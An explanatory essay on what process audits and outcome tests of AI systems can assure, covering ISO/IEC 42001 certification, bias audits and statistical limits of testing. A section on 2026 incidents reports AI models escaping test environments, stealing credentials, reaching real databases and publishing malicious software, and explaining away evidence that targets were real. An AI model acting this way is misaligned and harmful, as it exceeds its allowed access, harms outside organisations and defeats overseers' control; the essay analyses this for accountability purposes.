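# Process audits and outcome tests of AI systems: what assurance each gives

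## What an AI audit examines and what assurance means

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, and reports the findings to people who must decide whether to trust the system. The practice grew out of inspections of companies' software and quality procedures, model testing in computer science, and safety certification of consumer products. The research field is young; *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates it to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms. Companies now commission audits to manage their own risks, some legislators require them (New York City does so for automated hiring tools), and campaigners run them to inform the public about what companies do.

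The term "AI audit" covers two different activities. A process audit examines how an organisation governs, documents and controls its AI work. An outcome test measures what an AI system does, in trials or in use, and an audit based on such tests is an outcome audit.

A hypothetical supplier sells a CV-screening tool that uses a language model, rented from a larger company, to read job applications and rank them for a recruiter. The supplier gives a prospective buyer two documents. The first is a certificate that the supplier's management system (the policies, roles, records and reviews by which it runs its AI work) conforms to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The second is a bias-test report from an outside firm, which ran 10,000 past applications through the tool. The tool selected 30% of the men and 27% of the women, so the impact ratio for women, which is their selection rate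 divided by that of the group selected most often, was 0.90.

The buyer can conclude from the certificate that an auditor looked at how the supplier manages its AI work and found that it met the standard's requirements at the time, for the activities within the certificate's scope. The certificate does not establish that the tool picks good candidates or treats women and men alike, because an auditor of management systems doesn't have to run the tool.

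The buyer can conclude from the bias report that one version of the tool, on one set of applications, selected women at nine-tenths of the rate for men. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user has to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. The ratio may change if the buyer's applicants differ from the 10,000 or the supplier switches to a newer language model, and the report gives the buyer no reason to think that the supplier would notice.

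A buyer who relies on the certificate has to infer that good management leads to good behaviour. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built and piloted a method for assessing process and outcomes together in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They take that link as a widely accepted premise and concede that a rigorous proof would need long studies across many fields. With the bias report, the buyer has to infer how the system will behave in use from how it behaved in a trial. This inference is easier to check because the buyer can repeat the test on its own applicants, but it must keep repeating it.

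Much also depends on who conducts the audit. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier or hires someone to do so. A third-party auditor belongs neither to the audited organisation nor to its customers. According to Mökander and colleagues, internal auditors can see nearly everything, but they may collude with their colleagues, and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. They add that outsiders are better placed to correct a flattering self-report but often cannot get access to the evidence. Definitions of "third party" also vary. Kim and colleagues include any individuals outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. Buyers who see the phrase "third-party" may therefore want to ask who employed and paid the auditor.

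### What accountants mean by assurance

In accounting, assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim, which someone gives after examining evidence against set criteria. *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), known as ISAE 3000, sets the rules for giving assurance on matters other than past financial information. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the profession worldwide.

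In the framework that the board issued with the standard, an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, a suitable subject, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written report. The parties are the one responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it, and the intended users who will rely on the result. The practitioner must be independent and cannot be either of the other two, although the responsible party may hire the practitioner. Both process audits and outcome tests of AI systems can fit this framework. The board's examples of possible subjects include the effectiveness of procedures for hiring and training staff, which is a matter of process, and the fitness for purpose of a software package.

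The result of an evaluation depends on its criteria. In the board's example of customer satisfaction, one evaluator might count the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they would reach different results about the same firm. The meaning of "fair" varies at least as much. The bias tester chose to compare the rates at which the tool selected men and women. A tester who compared older with younger applicants, or measured how often the tool rejected people who would have done the job well, might have reached a different verdict. Under the framework, the intended users must be able to see the criteria, so a buyer who reads that a tool has passed an "independent fairness assessment" but cannot see the criteria has not received assurance in the accountants' sense.

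The board distinguishes two levels of assurance by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. That risk has up to three components. The information may be prone to error, the organisation's controls may fail to catch the error, and the practitioner's procedures may also fail to detect it. In the supplier's case, a tool that learned from past hiring decisions may well have picked up old prejudices, the supplier may miss them in its reviews, and the auditor's sample may be too small to reveal them. A process audit mainly examines the supplier's controls, while an outcome test checks for the error directly, within the limits of its sample.

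For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the supplier has complied with the criteria in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the supplier has not complied. Readers can recognize limited assurance by this double negative, which means that the practitioner looked where faults were more likely and found no material ones. This is weaker than concluding that the claim is right.

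Limited assurance can lie anywhere between confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" and confidence just short of reasonable assurance, so the practitioner's report has to summarise the procedures. The IAASB staff's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) explains that an auditor of financial statements obtains reasonable assurance, while an accountant who reviews them obtains limited assurance, which it calls substantially lower. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

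Some reports give no assurance. A client may ask a practitioner to carry out a fixed list of procedures and report the factual findings without drawing a conclusion from them. A bias-test report that only sets out selection rates resembles the report from such an engagement. It may still be useful, but readers have to draw their own conclusions. The board instructs practitioners not to make such a report look like an assurance report by inappropriately using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review".

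### Governance, model and application audits

The accountants' scheme helps readers judge how far they can rely on an examination, but not which parts of an AI system need examining. Mökander and colleagues address that second question for large language models, the systems trained on vast bodies of text that underlie products like the supplier's tool. One company makes such a model and many others build on it. An auditor who examines only the finished product arrives too late to deal with some faults, such as those in the training data, while an auditor who examines only the model cannot know what people will do with it. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose audits at three layers.

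A *governance audit* is a process audit of the company that makes the model. The auditors review whether its management structures can catch the risks specific to language models, document the model's development (its purpose, design choices, training data and tests), and map who is responsible for what. They need the fullest access, including to staff, premises and internal documents.

A *model audit* examines a model after its initial training and before anyone adapts or deploys it. The model has no particular use yet, so the auditors pick characteristics that will carry over into many uses. Mökander and colleagues give four examples: performance across tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. The auditors need access to the model's workings and training data, but not to the company's internal affairs.

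An *application audit* examines a product built on the model. Auditors review the product's function, checking whether its purpose is lawful and within the uses the model's maker intended. They also review the impact of its outputs on different groups of people, which they should assess before release and keep assessing afterwards. Black-box access, which only lets auditors send inputs to a system and see its outputs, is often enough for the measurements.

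Each layer of auditing uses information from the others. Application auditors need the model auditors' account of the model's limitations to check whether the product's developer allowed for them. They also need the list of intended and disallowed uses that the model's maker has to define during its governance audit. They produce logs of what happened in use, which the maker needs to redesign the model and correct its documentation. Governance auditors then check that the maker has a way to take in that feedback and a plan for monitoring after release, since nobody can verify such a plan by testing outputs.

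The supplier's bias report belongs to the application layer, where Mökander and colleagues think discrimination is best assessed, because what counts as unjust discrimination varies with context and jurisdiction. The report covers only one kind of impact, measured once. The certificate fits none of the scheme's layers. It is evidence about the governance of a firm that builds on someone else's model, whereas the scheme's governance audits are for the model's maker. Mökander and colleagues considered adding process audits of downstream firms but left them out because the number of such firms would make the audits difficult to implement. The buyer therefore has no evidence about the rented model or the company behind it, and no sign that the bias tester saw an account of that model's known weaknesses.

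Mökander and colleagues base their case for this blueprint on earlier research and do not report a trial of it, so their claim that the three audits together are enough to identify the risks of language models is a hypothesis. Their more modest claim, that the audits give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them, is easier to accept. But it is awkward for buyers, who usually receive whatever documents a supplier happens to have.

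### How loosely people use the word "audit"

Researchers disagree on how to use the terms "audit" and "assurance". Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for the examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers process. They credit this distinction to business accounting, but IAASB staff distinguish the terms differently, defining an audit as assurance about financial statements or other past financial information. Mökander and colleagues apply "audit" to both process and outcomes.

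Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give some measure of how loosely the word "audit" is used. They searched for audits of system integration, which examine how an AI model works together with its data, its users and the other systems around it, and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. About two-thirds of the 58 conceptualise or propose an audit instead of applying an existing method. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and only 44.8% use the word "auditor". Together, the documents propose to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Some describe an audit of a system but measure only the model inside it. Davis and colleagues compare these documents with aerospace practice, where an audit requires an independent outsider, a traceable procedure under a standard, and tests at the same level as the faults in question. They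 conclude that most of what they found is closer to evaluation than to audit.

The figures cover only part of the field. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, mostly in academic databases, and left out the published standards of ISO and the engineering body IEEE, so the review includes little commercial certification work. But it still shows buyers that a report labeled an "audit" was not necessarily done by an outside examiner or against fixed criteria.

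Official bodies tend to back a mix of techniques. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) describes accountability as a chain in which documentation and access make independent evaluations possible, including audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and these evaluations lead to consequences through liability and regulation. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is more about building a market than choosing methods, but it also combines professional skills and access to information with funding for new technical tools. This work was still under way in September 2026, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) described a consortium drafting a code of ethics and a fund opening for applications. The government's website now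 labels the roadmap as a paper of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and by November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) was writing to Andy Burnham as prime minister. It is unclear whether the Burnham government has formally kept the roadmap.

People use audit terms inconsistently, but they also disagree about what deserves trust. Some would audit the organisation, because its managers decide what gets built, tested and corrected, and no tester can anticipate every use. Others would test the system, because job applicants, for example, are directly affected by a hiring tool's rankings rather than its supplier's policies. Still others distrust both approaches until auditors are independent and their findings have consequences. They warn of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports.

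## Auditing the management process

The procedure behind the CV-screening supplier's certificate usually takes a few months. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, but they leave the audits to private certification bodies, which are paid by the companies they audit. By August 2026, certified companies included AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, according to CEPA, a policy institute that called the standard AI's first global trust mark.

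### From scope statement to certificate

The supplier first decides what the certificate will cover. The scope statement names the activities, products and sites in the supplier's management system. The supplier must also determine whether it counts as a producer, provider or user of AI. A company may certify some products and leave out others. AWS, for example, refers customers to its certificate for the list of services in scope. A buyer should therefore check that the scope names the CV tool.

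Next the supplier assesses the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex to the standard lists possible controls. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 under nine objectives, covering areas such as impact assessment, data management and the life cycle of a system. The supplier records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for the controls it leaves out. Because each supplier chooses its own controls, two certified companies may have committed to different ones. The supplier doesn't have to publish the statement, so a buyer has to ask for it.

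Several of the controls require the supplier to define how it will verify and validate its systems and by what criteria, monitor their performance in operation, and keep logs of events. But the standard sets no pass mark for behaviour, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio, and does not prescribe a calculation like the one in New York's bias audits. An auditor can object if the supplier listed bias as a risk and never measured it, but the standard provides no threshold for challenging a supplier that measured bias and decided an impact ratio of 0.70 was good enough.

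The audit has two stages, which Tamura (2025) describes from the certifier's side in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. (Tamura and Sigman both work for Schellman, a firm that sells these audits.) In Stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditors read the scope statement, the policies, the risk and impact methods and the Statement of Applicability, and tell the supplier about any weaknesses in the design. The supplier then usually has four to twelve weeks to fix them.

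In stage 2, which takes from three days to nine or more, the auditors check whether the supplier does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. If the supplier's procedure calls for a bias test before every release, for example, the auditors would ask for the test reports from some past releases, see who approved them and find out what happened after a bad result, without having to repeat the tests.

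A failure to meet a requirement is a *nonconformity*. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, lists the certification rules clause by clause. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but it may accept a plan to correct a minor one. A client can therefore be certified while it still has minor nonconformities that both it and the certifier know about.

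The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit and do a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Tamura, and often covers only a sample of the controls. The auditors look at complaints, earlier nonconformities, the supplier's internal audits and any changes. A supplier that switched to a newer language model the week after a visit might not have to discuss it with an auditor for a year. But if the change was large enough to affect the management system, the supplier's contract requires it to tell the certifier at once.

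### What a sample can catch

Even in the initial audit, which covers every applicable control, the auditors look at only some of the records. The rules require them to tell the client that their evidence came from a sample and that this introduces uncertainty.

Suppose a company has 40 AI systems in scope and the auditor picks the records of 5 at random. If one system is faulty, the chance that the auditor looks at its records is 5/40, or 12.5%. Fresh random samples of five at the next two surveillance audits would raise the chance to 1 − 0.875³, about 33%, over the life of the certificate. Even an auditor who looks at the faulty system's records may miss the fault, because the records may be in perfect order.

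An auditor is much more likely to detect a lapse when it is widespread. If the company skipped its bias test on 20 of the 40 systems, the chance that at least one of them falls into the sample of five is about 98%. If it skipped the test on four, the chance is about 43%. So a process audit is a reasonable way to learn whether a company generally follows its own procedures, but a poor way to learn whether one particular system is sound, which is what the buyer of the CV tool wants to know.

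Under the rules, auditors choose evidence for stage 2 based on risk, so they need not sample at random. An auditor who examines the hiring tool and skips the office chatbot will do better than these odds, provided that the company's own risk assessment identifies the right systems.

### The rules for certifiers

A certificate gives little assurance if anyone can issue one. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified company before ISO had published the final standard. Accreditation is meant to prevent this. A national accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and watches it conduct an audit before allowing it to issue accredited certificates.

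ISO (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. It may not outsource the certification audit, and under the older general rules, the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, an auditor reviewing its own work, but the client still pays the certifier's fee.

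Auditors need only modest experience. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in audits of this kind. The team as a whole must know the technical fields in scope. Because few people have led such audits, for the first couple of years the standard lets team leaders qualify with experience of information-security audits instead.

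Clients have some influence over what auditors see. They agree the dates in advance, may object to members of the audit team, and must declare beforehand if they will withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certifier then must decide whether it can still audit adequately, and must refuse to proceed if it can't.

Two further rules help buyers. The certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a supplier that advertises a "42001-certified hiring tool" is misusing it. The certifier must also confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks. According to a note in the general rules, such an audit is not a legal compliance audit, although the auditors consider whether the management system can keep the client within the law.

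### Frameworks and laws that look at process

Many American companies use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, in addition to the ISO standard or in place of it. The framework sorts the work into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility and set policy), *map* (work out the context of a system and its risks), *measure* (analyse and test for those risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them, and do it). It is voluntary, lets each organisation choose how much risk to tolerate, and has no certificate. A supplier's claim to follow it is therefore the supplier's own assessment, unless the supplier can show that someone else has examined its work.

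The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to run a quality management system. This system must have written procedures for design, data, risk management, monitoring after sale, and testing before, during and after development. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements.

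The provider does this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment, education and credit scoring. It checks its quality system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, need an outside body unless they have fully applied officially recognised standards or the Commission's own specifications. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves an outside body. An EU buyer of the CV tool might therefore receive a legally valid declaration that nobody outside the supplier has examined. An ISO certificate would show that an outside body had checked the supplier, but against different requirements from the Act's.

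The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published a quality-management standard for providers of high-risk systems. CEPA explains that companies following the standard will be presumed compliant once the European Commission formally recognises it, and that it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but the two are not interchangeable.

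Process audits can also include tests. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit before launch, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors probe the system for failures, compare the results with the company's declared principles, and can recommend against a launch.

An algorithmic impact assessment starts earlier, when an organisation writes down the effects it expects a system to have and how it will limit the harm. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that companies will tend to shape this requirement to suit their own managerial and legal interests, because regulators must leave much to the people who know the technology. He still sees value in the documents because regulators could learn from them how companies make these decisions.

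China goes further than the ISO standard by requiring numerical test results as well as documentation. Providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion must file with the authorities and submit a security assessment. Under the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. Acceptable answers must also conform to the state's political requirements, so the assurance a pass gives depends on what the standard counts as acceptable.

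Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that under Senate Bill 315 an independent auditor must examine every year from 2028 whether the developer complies with the act and how good its internal controls are, and that the developer must publish a redacted report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors will get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. But each developer writes the safety framework the law requires it to follow, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, so a company could get a good report by following undemanding rules.

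### The case for auditing the process

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to inspect a developer's records even when buyers care about what the system does. Some faults leave no visible trace in the finished product. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a weakness that testers of the final model are unlikely to notice, and no test of outputs will establish whether the developer had the right to use its data. The paper compares AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee design and production because nobody can tell from the end product alone that it is safe.

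Tests also go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image input and image generation. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which chained language model calls to carry out multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues point out that OpenAI had not anticipated such uses in its evaluations. A process audit can at least check whether a company watches for new uses and has someone with the authority to respond.

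An auditor can also compare a model's results with the developer's forecast of what it would be able to do. The developer has to write this forecast down before training, because nobody can reconstruct an honest one afterwards. If the model does much more than the developer predicted, that is a warning that the developer understands it poorly.

Companies use their strongest models internally before release, often to help build the next ones, and rules that apply only when a product reaches the public do not cover this use. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and worry that the people responsible no longer understand it. They object that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check whether management processes exist but not whether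 staff know what they are building. This slightly understates stage 2, in which auditors also check whether people follow the processes, but a reviewer can follow a procedure and approve code without understanding it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people behind an important piece of research at short notice. As in a thesis defence, the researchers would have to answer without AI assistance. Work would stop if nobody could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried this at a frontier company. They calculate that if a tenth of projects would fail, a pilot would need 22 audits for a 90% chance of catching at least one failure.

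I find these arguments convincing on what process auditors are able to reach.

They leave open how often auditors reach it. Manheim and colleagues think fixed standards can do harm because they multiply and become outdated, and would prefer a standing board that keeps revising audit methods. ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no particular tests, so it becomes outdated less easily but also has no pass mark.

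### Evidence from older standards

Management systems were certified in other fields long before AI, and researchers have checked whether certification changes results. ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, likewise sets no limits on what a factory may emit. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions and compliance, and for the likelihood that cleaner firms were keener to join.

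This is decent evidence that certification can improve outcomes without a pass mark. But the improvement is an average, and many certified plants may have improved little. All the facilities, certified or not, also had to report their emissions to the government, so researchers could compare them and managers had a figure to reduce. Buyers of AI hiring tools have no comparable public record of wrongful rejections.

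The standard warning is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast-implant maker whose quality system was approved by the German certifier TÜV Rheinland under EU medical-device law. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and in that time did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records, test devices or visit unannounced unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

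Unlike most suppliers, PIP set out to deceive its auditors. But the weakness it exploited is also present in AI certification, where auditors agree audit dates with the client and need not test the product. The rules allow visits at short notice to follow up complaints, but these help only if somebody has already noticed a problem.

### Certified companies and the intrusions of 2026

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, had left the connection open. One model took credentials and reached a database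 of real records. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout. It announced the certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and Bodkin and colleagues found it in an international register in July 2026. Its scope covers the Claude models and the research and development supporting them. OpenAI also appeared in the register that month, around the time it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

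The coincidence shows that a company can be certified without having its test environments under control. It does not show whether certification makes such incidents rarer. That would require a comparison with similar uncertified companies, which could be skewed because companies that search their records will find more incidents than those that don't. It is also unclear whether Schellman, which certified both companies, missed anything it should have seen. Neither company's Statement of Applicability is public, so outsiders cannot tell which controls applied to tests on a partner's machines, and the auditors may never have sampled those records.

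Still, much of what went wrong at Anthropic is what a process audit normally checks. The company said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have exposed the problem sooner. An auditor could have asked for proof of either. Anthropic discovered the intrusions only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed the intrusions.

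Better isolation would have prevented the intrusions without changing the models' conduct. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It admitted that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment this severe.

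## Testing what the system does

Even a direct test of a system's behavior can miss a serious fault, as Anthropic's test did. What such a test proves depends on choices the tester makes before running it.

The tester first chooses a harm to look for, such as bias against women in the CV-screening tool. The tester then chooses a measure of that harm, a test population that resembles the people the tool will screen, and a threshold for acceptable results. A tester who leaves these choices open until the results are in can try several samples and measures and report the most flattering result. The tester then runs the system, records its version and settings, and repeats the test when the model or the applicants change.

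### Two tests by outsiders

Outsiders can sometimes run these tests without the maker's cooperation. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used only black-box access to test three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared error rates by gender and skin type. Microsoft's service misclassified 6.3% of all the faces, but 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

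*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs after all three companies had released new versions. It also added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, original test | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
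| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first study had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those the named companies started with. This suggests that publication prompted the improvement, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored earlier. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces.

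In the other well-known case, the fault was in what the system predicted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. A tester who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed the software.

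The researchers compared the scores of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital with their health records. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them automatically for the programme. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share to 46.5%. Choosing a better prediction target achieved part of this increase. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group in a version the researchers trained to predict chronic illness, against 14.1% in a version trained to predict costs. The researchers needed the health records for all of these findings, so black-box access alone would not have been enough.

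### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit is an outcome test in which the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another, the rates are 20% and 30%, and the impact ratio for the group with the lower rate is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

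US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Chance can also affect the ratio substantially in groups this small. The 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.94, and a tool that picked a quarter of these applicants at random would produce a ratio below 0.8 in about one audit in five.

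If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose two groups have 200 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 from one group and 4 from the other, the published ratio would be 1.0, but the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.25.

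Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 of these audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law prescribes. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also lets them use test data when there are too few real records, and some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits give no information about the tool.

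Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and her colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, 50 unknown applicants would put the lower group's rate between 16% and 36%, and its impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2 if the other group's rate stayed at 30%. Where audits disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts all the missing people in one group. If they had the same make-up as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

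Besides these faults in the test and in how auditors carried it out, the law had problems of scope and enforcement that would have weakened even a perfect test. *Code & conduct* (Groves 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute based on interviews with auditors and other experts, found only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. This low count doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. One interviewee said the definition of covered tools had become narrower after heavy lobbying. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly.

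The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's team found 17, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. This made employers that published nothing harder to catch than those that published a bad ratio.

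Groves credits the law with giving auditors a standard test. Groves also reports that, according to the auditors, the law led some companies to adopt better practices more widely.

### A fair tool that measures nothing

Even with a broader scope and stricter inspectors, a bias audit would not show that a hiring tool works. A tool that picked a quarter of 10,000 men and 10,000 women at random would typically have an impact ratio of about 0.98. That ratio would be better than those of most tools on the market, but the tool's selections would give the employer no information about the applicants.

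Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that hiring audits in general can overlook whether a tool's underlying claim is sound. Some vendors claim to infer trustworthiness from a face in a video interview, or job performance from a game. If such a claim is baseless, an auditor who checks only whether the tool works "as intended" and treats groups equally will miss the main fault. An audit of a single tool can also miss bias from an earlier stage. If the software that invites people to apply reaches mostly men, a CV-ranking tool that treats men and women alike will still produce a shortlist of mostly men.

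They propose a matrix of seven elements that an auditor should fill in for each tool:

- the tool's name
- the stage of hiring at which it operates
- its goal
- the data it uses
- its function, or how it turns the data into a result
- the assumption that makes the result useful
- the "epistemological roots" of that assumption, meaning where the idea came from and what its critics say

Codility, which sets programming exercises, relies on the assumption that performance in a coding test predicts job skills. Humantic, which draws on CVs and on LinkedIn and Twitter profiles, relies on the assumption that personality predicts how well someone fits a job. The assumption about coding tests is much easier to believe, but an impact ratio would not distinguish between the two.

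Sloane and her colleagues filled in these examples from public information. A full assessment would require interviewing developers and hiring managers and inspecting the data and models, so it would overlap with a process audit. The matrix also only makes the assumption explicit. To test it, someone has to compare the tool's scores with later job performance, but employers have little information about the people they rejected.

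### What a clean result proves

Many safety tests look for rare failures, and a good result is that none occurs. If a system passes all 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, because a system that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all ((1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score is therefore compatible with up to about 3,000 failures per million uses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 10 failures per million would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

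This bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 prompts were ten rewordings each of 100 situations, they might provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the bound would be nearer 3%. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, who search for inputs that make a system fail.

Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on what the system is for. A misread phone number on a CV is a nuisance, while a misread dose on a prescription can kill. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that safety can be judged only for a defined use. Engineers in other fields first define the conditions in which a system will operate, then list the possible hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, and decide how much risk is tolerable. A general-purpose model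 has no defined use, so a high score on a safety benchmark does not show that it is safe for any particular job.

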